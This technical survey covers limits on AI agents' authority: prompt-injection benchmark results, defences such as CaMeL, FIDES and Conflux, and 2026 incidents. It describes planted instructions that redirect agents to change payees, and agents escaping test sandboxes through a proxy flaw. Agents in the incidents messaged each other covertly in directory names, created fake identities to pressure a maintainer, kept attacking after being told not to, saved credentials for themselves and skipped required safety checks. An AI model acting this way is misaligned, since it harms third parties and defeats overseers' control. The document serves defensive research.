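AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals, divided among four simulated settings. It pairs each task with every goal in the same setting, for a total of 949 cases. In each case, it plants an instruction in the data that the agent's tools return. A program then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

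Alhindi used AgentDojo's banking and messaging settings, which have 249 cases and 37 tasks, and ran each case three times. The agent had a channel either for every function or only for those in AgentDojo's solution to the task. The model saw descriptions of every function in both arrangements, so only the capabilities differed.

| | Every function | Only the task's functions |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 358 of 747 (48%) | 52 of 747 (7%) |
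| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |

With the restricted channels, the model made 2,095 calls to functions it didn't have, and the kernel refused them all. Some ordinary tasks failed because the model called a function it didn't need and the kernel refused the call. Alhindi found neither drop in completed tasks statistically significant, but a test with 37 tasks could easily miss a real loss of ten percentage points.

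A fooled model doesn't always make every call that an attack needs. Alhindi therefore replaced the model with a script that did the user's task and then made every call the attacker wanted. With every function available, the script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases. With only the task's functions available, the kernel stopped 181 of those 248 attacks (73%), and 67 still succeeded. An adversary who controls every call therefore succeeds about 27% of the time, compared with 7% when the model makes the calls. Much of the difference comes from the model failing to carry out attacks that its capabilities allowed.

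The restricted grants were a best case, because Alhindi took them from a known solution to each task. Someone choosing the grants before seeing the task would probably allow more. All the tests used one older model, gpt-4o-mini. The prototype was a debugging build on an emulated Arm processor, in a configuration that seL4's proofs don't cover.

### Attacks that need no extra access

Of the 358 attacks that succeeded with every function available, the kernel stopped 233 in the restricted arrangement by refusing a function they needed. Another 90 failed for other reasons, such as the model ignoring the planted instruction on that run, and 35 succeeded again. The other 17 successes in the restricted arrangement were attacks that had failed on the corresponding run with every function available.

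About half of the successful attacks used `send_money`. An agent needs this function to pay a bill, and a capability for it lets the agent pay any recipient. A designer could wrap the function so that it pays only one supplier, but then somebody has to choose the supplier before the agent reads the bill.

### A safe set of agents can make an unsafe team

Meta's Rule of Two is a rule of thumb for limiting the damage from prompt injection. It allows an agent at most two of three properties: reading untrusted text, reaching private data, and changing something or sending something out. Every member of the payments team passes:

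| Agent | Untrusted text | Private data | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Supplier email | None | Nothing |
| Invoice | None | Orders and receipts | Ledger |
| Coordinator | None | Bank status | Ledger, list of payees, whether other agents run |
| Approval | None | Orders and receipts | Ledger, approvals |
| Payment | None | Bank status | Ledger, payments |

But the agents also pass text to each other. Alhindi's program checks the whole team before it runs:

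1. List the functions that each agent's capabilities allow, and which of the three properties each function gives it.
2. Draw an arrow from agent X to agent Y if X can write something that Y can read, through a link or a shared tool.
3. Follow the arrows from every agent that reads untrusted text. Call the set of agents that this text can reach *R(U)*. Do the same for private data to get *R(P)*.
4. The team fails if any agent in both *R(U)* and *R(P)* can change something.

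Supplier email can pass from the email agent to the invoice agent and then to the coordinator. The invoice agent also writes notes in the ledger, which the approval and payment agents read, so untrusted text can reach all five agents. Four of them also see private data and can change something, so the team fails.

The program builds its graph from the same specification that the kernel enforces, so it includes every channel and link that an agent can use. A person still has to label each function correctly. Like the take-grant calculation, the check shows only what is possible. It finds the agents that a stranger's text could reach, but doesn't predict whether a model will pass the text on.

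To see what happens in practice, Alhindi sent the team an email that appeared to come from a real supplier. It contained a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account before approving payment. Alhindi ran the original team 40 times. Then Alhindi replaced the email agent with a parser, an ordinary program that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, and ran the new team 40 times:

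| Outcome | With the email agent | With the parser |
|---|---|---|
| The note reached the coordinator | 23 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| The coordinator changed a supplier's account | 7 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| The team paid the attacker | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The original team lost no money because it had approved each invoice with the old account before the change. The next payment to that supplier would have gone to the attacker's account. If the two teams were equally vulnerable, the chance that all seven account changes happened in the original team would be less than 1%.

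The new team passes the check because Alhindi treats the parser's output as trusted. An attacker can still choose the invoice number and the total, so a false invoice that matches a real order might get through. A parser can't help a team that has to read free text, such as a customer's complaint. In that case, the designer has to remove some links or limit what the exposed agents can see and do.

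### Access to a tool and approval of a call

Common software for building agents has the same gap as the payment function in AgentDojo. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorised before running it. If a model supplies a properly formatted account number, the software passes it to the tool.

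Developers can add such a check themselves, and Stripe's servers, which the audit didn't cover, may make further checks. To demonstrate the default behaviour, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a call to redirect a merchant's income to an attacker's account, and LangChain ran it on a simulated payment system.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, checks each call against the operator's policy. The tool and any restricted value, such as an account number, must be on a list. An amount must be below a ceiling, and a repeatable action such as a payment needs a key that identifies the request. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails these checks. The ceiling applies to each payment and doesn't limit the total.

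An early version of ScopeGate didn't count a payment of NaN dollars as above the ceiling. NaN is a special value that computers use for results that aren't numbers, and any test of whether it is greater than something comes out false. After Mellafe Zuvic fixed this, ScopeGate refused all 48 hand-written attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could learn from each refusal. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a further test. These numbers are small, but the check is simple, since an account is either on the list or not. The guarantee holds only if the operator knows the acceptable values in advance and no model can influence the list.

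### Progent: rules for each task

Fixed lists don't suit an assistant that gets a different request every hour. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the rules from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a particular email:

1. The initial policy allows only a search for that email.
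2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes letting the agent read messages and post to Slack. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent finds the user's Slack name. The model proposes allowing posts to that name only. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.
4. One of the messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it and proposes allowing email, Progent again requires approval.

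A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, compares each new policy with the old one. It looks for any call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. If there is none, then:

`calls allowed by the new policy ⊆ calls allowed by the old policy`

By induction, the set of allowed calls never grows between approvals, however many revisions the model makes.

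On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o as the model. In that test, Progent automatically approved every change that widened the policy, so the result shows how well the model wrote policies but provides little evidence for the guarantee. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every such change, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of revisions widened the policy, so the reviewer would have had few decisions to make.

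Progent assumes that the user's request is honest. Shi and colleagues also state that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs. For example, a seller might hide text on a web page that persuades a shopping agent to choose the seller's product.

### CaMeL: a plan that strangers' text cannot change

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the system works as follows:

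1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter sends the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into a variable that the planning model never sees.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its origin. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against a policy. The designers call these tags capabilities, although they are labels on data and not references to objects.

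A hidden instruction can change a value the program uses, such as the account number on a bill, but it can't add a step. A policy can refuse a payment if the recipient was taken from an email. Hidden text can also affect which branch of the program runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives the example of a fake button that could make an agent that works by looking at a screen take a dangerous branch already in its plan.

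CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a team of agents, all using CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent kept the database text in a variable, as it should, but included that text in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan.

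Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving each request two parts: instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and data, which it doesn't. The interpreter rejects any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output. They call the result multi-CaMeL, and tested it on a version of AgentDojo in which teams do the tasks, with 949 attacks for each model:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
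|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without any protection, so these fixed attacks can no longer show whether a defence helps a model like this one. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt to a particular model do better. Multi-CaMeL should hold against such attackers because untrusted text never reaches a planner.

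On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 points for those two models. The experiments used no policies on data, so they tested whether an attacker could change the plan, but not whether an attacker could change an account number within it.

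A system that tags data can also leak information through the requests it blocks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent that reads private notes and a public email. The interpreter blocks any outgoing request based on the notes, and a machine-checked proof shows that this keeps the notes secret however the quarantined model behaves. But an attacker who can see the contents of blocked requests can learn about the notes. Showing only the name of the blocked tool is harmless. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports further holes in CaMeL's defences and uses a formally verified interpreter instead.

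### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which gives the planning model more freedom than CaMeL does. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything the agent makes from several sources is untrusted if any source is, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

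FIDES checks two main rules before a tool call, depending on the tool:

- An important action, such as a payment, must not depend on untrusted data.
- Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

Like CaMeL, FIDES keeps untrusted data in variables. The planner may open a variable, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. The planner can also send a quarantined model a yes-or-no question about the contents, as L3M does with web pages. A policy can let an important action depend on the answer, which carries at most one bit.

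With GPT-4o and the rules switched on, Costa and colleagues found no successful attack on AgentDojo. The benchmark's scoring counted three, but they examined and rejected them. Some of the disputed cases in their tests were attacks that only changed the agent's text, or actions the rules allowed, so "no successful attacks" means that no attack broke the rules. Without the rules, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES.

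The rules stopped many ordinary tasks too:

| Setting | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

A better model narrows the gap. In the travel setting, FIDES completed 68% of tasks with OpenAI's o1.

FIDES relies on correct labels for every source. Its secrecy guarantee covers direct copying of data, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tool calls. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because preventing such inferences would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent had read something private.

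A successor to FIDES from the same group gives the planner the labels and rules so that it can take them into account. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that the successor completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks without human approval than FIDES did, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. Part of the reduction comes from letting a user vouch for text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user misses a hidden instruction in that email, the agent will treat the instruction as trusted.

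### Conflux: permission from everyone involved

An organisation usually already has records of who may do what. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, use these records instead of a new set of labels. An agent may take an action only if every person whose information influenced it has permission for that action:

`permitted actions = actions that every influencing person may take`

Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record using a report that Ben wrote. The agent can do so only if both Ava and Ben are allowed to update customer records. If the report contains a hidden instruction to make a payment, the agent can follow it only if both are allowed to make payments, even if Conflux doesn't detect the attack.

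Each new source can only reduce what the agent may do, so the order of work matters. An agent that makes Ava's payment before it opens a stranger's document can complete both jobs. If it opens the document first, Conflux blocks the payment.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action goes beyond the permissions of anyone who influenced it, under five assumptions:

- Every action with an outside effect passes through the check.
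- The system records everyone whose information affected the action.
- The software applies the rule correctly.
- The permissions are current, and the action that runs is the one that the system checked.
- The list of people is complete and not empty.

The requirement to record every influence is the hardest to meet. If Ava copies a stranger's text into a new document and the system lists only Ava as its author, the calculation omits the stranger. A hostile mail gateway could also influence the agent by delivering one honest message and holding back another that contradicts it. The records would then list only the author of the delivered message, not the gateway.

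Buckley and Schroeder de Witt haven't yet shown that Conflux stops real attacks. In their AgentDojo runs, the agent only read data, so none of those runs tested whether Conflux would block a harmful action.

The main rule also covers only kinds of action, not their details. If Ben may make payments, a payment influenced by Ben passes even if his report names the wrong account to pay. Conflux has a separate check for such details. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) centres its design on this kind of check and requires separate authority for each protected detail. For example, a log from a failed software test can supply the path of the file to repair, but it can't determine which tool is used or establish that somebody approved the repair. In 400 coding runs, agents completed 231 tasks safely, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised actions.

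### A bill with the wrong account number

In the hardest cases, the user's request requires the agent to act on untrusted text. For example, a user might tell an agent to pay the bill in a file, when an attacker has replaced the account number on that bill.

| System | What happens to the payment | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 capabilities alone | It goes through | No protection against this attack |
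| ScopeGate | Refused unless the account is on the operator's list | A correct list |
| Progent | Needs approval, if the policy didn't already allow payments to any account | The initial policy and the approver |
| CaMeL | Refused, if the policy requires a trusted recipient | The policy |
| FIDES | Refused, because the account number is untrusted | The label on the file |
| Conflux | Refused unless everyone who influenced it may make payments | Accurate records of influence |

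ScopeGate can distinguish the tampered bill from a genuine one if its list includes the supplier's real account. The rules about origin treat both bills alike, because both account numbers come from the same file. These rules either block both payments or leave the decision to a person, who needs a reliable record of the supplier's account.

Even a correct list of approved accounts doesn't show that a supplier delivered the goods. A dishonest supplier on the list could send an inflated bill below the payment limit, and an agent could pay it without exceeding its authority.

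## Does the bound hold on the open internet?

On the open internet, the bound still limits what an agent can do to programs and files on the designer's side of the connection, but it rules out very little on the other side, because nobody has a model of the services and people there. In July 2026, AI agents being tested used internet access to create false identities, log in with other people's leaked credentials and break into another company's systems.

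### What one connection adds

In the earlier example with a bank, the agent could never obtain the payments program, because no reference joined their two groups. Suppose the user now gives the agent a network connection:

`agent → network → every reachable service and person`

If the network can't pass the agent references to local programs, the proof about those programs still holds, and the agent never obtains the user's payments program. But to show that no money leaves the account, an analyst must also know how the bank's website, the bank's staff and everyone else online would respond to the agent. The earlier proofs start from a list of objects and a fixed set of possible steps. Nobody can write such a list for the internet, and other people keep adding to the internet while the agent runs.

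An analyst has to treat the outside world like any other unfamiliar program, so the safe bound grows to everything that any reachable service or person might do on request. An agent can gain authority there in at least four ways that no initial grant lists:

- New accounts: many services give an account to anyone who asks, and the account comes with rights to post, store files or send messages.
- Flaws in other people's software: a service may do more than its owner intended when it receives an unusual request.
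- Leaked keys: a password is ordinary data, so an agent that finds one in a public file can use it.
- Persuaded people: someone may approve a change, run a program or send money because a message asked them to.

None of these breaks a rule about references, because on the agent's own computer a program has only sent data over a connection it is allowed to use. The new authority can also outlast the agent. An account stays open after the developer shuts the agent down, and another agent may find it.

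### A grant that was too wide

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw several of these routes in a single evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes agents that had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

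In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

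No agent broke out of its virtual machine. The sandbox enforced the limit AISI had chosen, which allowed access to the whole internet, so a proof that the sandbox worked correctly would have made no difference.

The figures don't show how often agents behave like this elsewhere. All the runs came from one evaluation, and later runs could build on what earlier ones had left online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete within its intended scope.

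AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) replayed the attack with simulated tools to find out how much such information would have helped. They took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

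With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This isn't a general failure rate, because an order in the user's own instructions might work better than one in a summary. But the results do show that a model's correct answer about what is allowed can't serve as a limit on what the model does.

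In October, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access was standard for AISI's cyber tests in July but no longer is.

### A flaw in the component that set the limit

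OpenAI had an incident in the same month, but its test environment was supposed to keep models off the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were only allowed to install software packages, through a proxy that fetched them from public registries and kept copies. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and used it to reach the internet. They were looking for answers to the test and guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. They broke into Hugging Face's systems using further flaws and login credentials that anyone could have found online.

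The proxy needed internet access to do its job. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, the agents made it send other requests on their behalf. This is the problem of Hardy's compiler again, because the agents supplied the address and the proxy supplied the right to connect to it. An analyst who looked only at the references would have seen that the bound included the internet from the start:

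`agent → package proxy → internet`

Only the proxy's code was supposed to limit this to packages, so the proxy was part of the trusted base. After an earlier break-in, OpenAI had blocked the known routes through the proxy and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way through. Blocking the known routes had not restored the bound, because it depended on the proxy having no flaws at all.

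The agents were also supposed to work separately, but they used the proxy to exchange messages. According to OpenAI's technical report, many agents shared the same credentials for the proxy, which let them leave files there for one another. At first, then, the separation between agents failed because they had been granted too much access, not because of a flaw like the one that let them reach the internet. After OpenAI rebuilt the proxy, the agents put their messages in directory names, a storage channel of the kind Lampson described.

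A third kind of failure is a configuration mistake, which can give an agent access without a deliberate grant or a flaw in the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

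| Incident | Intended access | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | The whole internet | The grant was too wide |
| OpenAI | Software packages only | The proxy in the trusted base had flaws |
| Anthropic | No internet | The starting state didn't match the plan |

A proof about the kernel wouldn't have closed any of these routes to the internet, because it takes the policy and starting state as given and doesn't cover a proxy that runs as an ordinary program.

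Better-behaved models would help, but they wouldn't replace a limit. In preliminary tests after its incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness it uses in its products could make models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. But the total risk would still grow with every run, as it would with a better filter.

### Lists of permitted hosts

A designer can narrow the bound by letting the agent connect only to certain hosts (machines or services at particular internet addresses). A firewall outside the agent's environment blocks all other connections. The bound is then whatever the permitted hosts might do at the agent's request.

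How much this helps depends on the hosts. A documentation site that only serves fixed pages is of little use to an attacker, although whoever runs it can read any data the agent puts in its requests. A site that hosts software projects is much more useful, because its users can publish files, write to strangers and start programs on its machines.

A permitted host that passes messages on can undo the restriction altogether. Suppose the list contains only a translation service, and the service will fetch and translate any web page whose address it receives:

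`agent → translation service → any website`

The agent's only connections through the firewall are to the translation service. But through that service it can read any public page, and it can send data to an attacker's site by putting the data in the address of the page it requests. A host that only stores messages can have a similar effect if someone else collects them. In OpenAI's incident, the agents used an account on an outside service as a relay, and also used public screenshot and text-sharing sites.

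To find the real bound, an analyst has to follow these links from host to host, much as the take-grant calculation follows links between programs. With outside services, the analyst usually can't see the links. A company may add a feature that fetches web pages without telling anyone who has put its site on a list, and the agent's authority would then grow even though the list hadn't changed.

### Microsoft's credential broker

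Many services that agents need also require a login. An agent that holds the password or key can use it for anything the account allows, or give it to someone else. A credential broker is a program that keeps the key and uses it on the agent's behalf.

In an August 2026 article, Microsoft describes the broker in its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. Two early failures, neither of which involved an attacker, led to the design:

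- The agent's temporary login for GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, expired. The agent read the source code of its own harness, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new credentials for itself.
- The agent needed to read the text in an image but had no tool for this, so it sent the image to a free service on the public internet. The image was only a test, but it could have been a customer's.

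Microsoft moved the code that the agent writes, and the tools it runs, into a small virtual machine. A proxy outside the machine blocks every connection that the rules don't allow. When the agent wants to send a code change to GitHub, the login works like this:

1. The program that sends the change asks for a credential in the usual way, but receives a handle that is useless anywhere except at the proxy.
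2. The program sends its request with the handle attached.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to this tool call, this destination and this operation, and that nobody has used it before.
4. The proxy replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential and forwards the request.
5. The handle stops working.

The real credential never enters the virtual machine, so the agent can't copy it into a file or reveal it in an answer. In this respect, the handle resembles a capability's index number in seL4.

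The broker can also restrict access more finely than a host list can. If the list includes GitHub, an agent could use a key meant for one project on another, whereas a handle works only for its own project. This limit holds only if the proxy also rejects credentials it didn't issue. Otherwise, an attacker could put a key to their own account in a document, and the agent could use it to upload a customer's data without leaving the permitted host.

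A hijacked agent can still ask the broker for every operation the rules allow, as often as they allow it, and the results can contain secrets. In one case, the agent found a password in a customer's files, repeated it in its report, and stored it in its memory with a reminder not to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before the results reach the model, but a filter can miss some.

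The broker also doesn't check whether an action is sensible. Microsoft's agent once had to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one. Microsoft now blocks deletions and requires a person to approve every other change.

Microsoft also reports that an action blocked in one tool was still available through another route, a failure of complete mediation that it has since fixed. It gives examples from its own product but no attack tests or proofs.

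Customers also have to choose the narrower limits. Microsoft offers three network settings and recommends the most controlled one for production systems, but the default is unrestricted access. Within a customer's cloud account, the agent's reach depends on the permissions the customer assigns it. If these cover a whole group of resources, the agent can manage everything in the group.

### Services that accept only narrow requests

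A broker or proxy with open internet access can expose the whole internet if its code has a flaw. Designers can avoid this by removing the connection itself. For example, OpenAI's package proxy could have been a store of approved packages, filled in advance, with no route to the internet:

`agent → package store`

If an agent took over this store completely, it could corrupt the packages or leave messages for other agents, but it still couldn't reach an outside website. The bound would hold regardless of the store's code, as long as something outside the store kept it disconnected from the internet.

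OpenAI removed the package proxy from the environment involved in the incident. It now bars high-risk work from "direct or transitive" internet access, where transitive access means access through another service. When a task needs internet content, such work may use only a service that supplies saved copies. Two independent layers of network controls enforce these rules, so a single flaw should no longer be enough to get out.

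Even a narrow request can carry information to whoever reads the service's records. If a store offers a million packages, an agent's choice of package carries up to about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000). Thirteen requests could therefore reveal a 256-bit key. Giving the agent a complete copy of the store on its own machine would close this channel, because the agent would no longer send requests.

An agent limited to a fixed collection of pages can do less. It can't install a package that came out yesterday or look up an unfamiliar error message. For a task such as comparing suppliers' current prices, the collection isn't enough, so the designer has to either accept a wider bound or give the browsing to a separate agent that holds nothing valuable.

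### Capabilities between machines

All these measures restrict the agent's side of the connection. If the services on the other side also used capabilities, the rules for passing references could extend across machines. OCapN (Object Capability Network) is a draft set of protocols for this, built around the Capability Transport Protocol (CapTP). Spritely Institute's *What is CapTP, and what does it enable?* describes CapTP as a way to program with object capabilities in "mutually suspicious networks" and notes that versions of it have existed for over two decades.

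Suppose Alice's machine holds an object that accepts invoices, and Alice wants a supplier's machine to use it. Alice's machine enters the object in a table for that connection and sends the supplier's machine the object's number in the table. The supplier's machine then refers to the object by that number, as programs did with Dennis and Van Horn's C-lists.

The supplier may want an accountant's machine to send invoices as well. Spritely Institute's *Introducing OCapN, interoperable capabilities over the network* lists "third-party handoffs" among CapTP's functions. A handoff applies Miller's rule of introduction across three computers. The supplier's machine gives the accountant's machine a signed message, and the accountant's machine presents it to Alice's machine to obtain its own reference.

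The protocol can therefore protect Alice's objects from hostile machines. Even if the supplier's machine misbehaves, it can use only the objects it has received references to, as long as Alice's machine follows the protocol correctly and the cryptography isn't broken.

The guarantee applies to the supplier's machine as a whole, so Alice can't control which programs on it use the reference, or stop the machine from forwarding requests for others. OCapN also lets people write a reference to an object as a string of text, so that machines can make first contact. If a stranger needs only that string to use the object, leaking it gives away the authority.

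Limiting what an agent can cause on someone else's machine is harder, because that machine's owner has to cooperate. Suppose Alice wants to let an agent pay one supplier up to $500 a month. She could put a wrapper in front of the bank's general payment service, but a flaw in the wrapper would expose the whole account. An object from the bank that could make only those payments would be safer, but the bank would have to write it, run it correctly and offer no easier way into the account. If the bank's website also accepted Alice's password, an agent that had found the password could ignore the $500 limit.

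CapTP can deliver Alice's request to the right object, but it can't show what code the bank runs in response. Most online services still rely on accounts and passwords, so an agent would find few such objects. Even if every service adopted the protocol, an agent able to send messages could still try to persuade the people who read them.

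## Can authority bounds replace limits on the physical state?

Authority bounds can't replace limits on the physical state when an agent's job is to change that state. They can permanently stop an agent from operating a chemical plant's valve. But if the agent has to operate the valve, somebody must also know which settings are dangerous, and that depends on the plant as well as on the software.

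Authority bounds and limits on the physical state are both invariants, but they rest on different knowledge. Designers write a kernel's rules, so they can list every step it can take. For a reactor vessel, engineers need an approximate model of its physical behavior and a bound on the model's error.

### A valve in a chemical plant

Suppose a vessel is safe as long as its pressure doesn't exceed 10 bar. At first, the agent only reads the pressure and writes reports:

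`agent → pressure gauge`

`operator's console → valve`

The gauge sends numbers and never passes on references, so the induction over references shows that the agent can never obtain the valve, whatever it outputs. Pressure doesn't appear in the proof, so the proof can't show that the vessel is safe. An operator's mistake or a fire could still burst the vessel.

Now suppose the agent adjusts the valve, which can let gas in or out. A small program, the filter, checks every setting that the agent requests. Let *p* be the pressure in bar, *u* the rate at which the valve changes it, in bar per minute, and *d* the effect of everything else, such as unexpected heating. The simplest model is:

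`rate of change of p = u + d`

The engineers assume that *d* never exceeds 0.4. The filter replaces any request that breaks this rule with the highest setting that satisfies it:

`u ≤ 0.5 × (10 − p) − 0.4`

| Pressure | Highest *u* allowed | Fastest possible rise, with *d* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bar | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 8 bar | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 9 bar | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 bar | −0.4 | 0 |

The possible rise shrinks to zero at 10 bar, so the pressure never crosses the limit. Control engineers call such a range forward invariant because a system that starts inside it stays inside. The quantity 10 − *p* is positive inside the range and zero at its edge, and they call it a control barrier function. This guarantee also holds whatever the agent outputs, but only while the engineers' assumptions about the plant are true.

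If *d* reaches 0.7, the pressure can settle at 10.6 bar, and if the valve can't vent gas faster than 0.4 bar per minute, the pressure keeps rising. A gauge that reads 0.4 bar too low lets the true pressure settle at 10.4 bar, even with *d* at 0.4. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) gives a theorem of this kind for errors in the measured state. It guarantees that the original safe range stays invariant up to a certain error, and that only a larger range does above it.

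Researchers have found ways to assume less about disturbances, but not to assume nothing:

- *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) learns an estimate of the disturbance from data, and its guarantee holds with respect to that estimate.
- van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, predict where a backup controller would take the system. They surround the predicted path with a widening tube that contains every path a bounded disturbance could cause.
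- *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (2025) doesn't need to know the size of the disturbance, as long as it is bounded. The method adds a correction that grows without limit near the edge of the safe range, but a real valve can open only so far.

| | The agent can't reach the valve | The pressure stays at or below 10 bar |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst must know | The rules for passing references, and who holds what at the start | How the pressure responds, the largest disturbance, the gauge's accuracy and the valve's capacity |
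| What can break it | A fault in the kernel or hardware, or a wrong grant | Any of those, or a plant that behaves differently from the model |
| What it leaves out | Other causes of high pressure | Harm at a safe pressure, such as a ruined batch |

The pressure guarantee also depends on an authority bound, because it fails if the agent can send commands directly to the valve or rewrite the filter's settings. A careful designer therefore uses a bound on references to make the filter the agent's only route to the valve, and a model of the plant to decide what the filter allows.

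Small errors in a physical model add up over a long run, just as a filter's failures do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. If *ε* is 1 in 100,000 and each step lasts a minute, a proof that relies on the model guarantees only a 0.5% chance that the system stays safe for a year, though the real chance may be much higher. The paper suggests verifying a system for a limited period, then moving it to a safe state unless it passes verification again.

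### PocketFlow: a model that can output anything

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves an authority bound for PocketFlow, a minimalist framework for building agents. A PocketFlow agent is a graph of steps joined by arrows. When the model chooses an action, the framework follows the matching arrow to the next step.

The proof represents the model as a procedure with no code inside it. This procedure can return any value of a type called `Action`, which has four variants. Nothing in the proof depends on how the model was trained or what it wants. Whatever sequence of actions it returns, the framework must obey three rules:

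- The agent reads files only inside its workspace folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It stops after a fixed number of steps.

A forbidden request counts as a step with no effect. Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It has three parts:

1. In an abstract model of the framework, no sequence of actions breaks the rules.
2. The detailed model of the framework starts in a state that matches the abstract one.
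3. For every action, each step of the detailed model matches a permitted step of the abstract one.

By induction, the detailed model obeys the rules throughout a run of any length.

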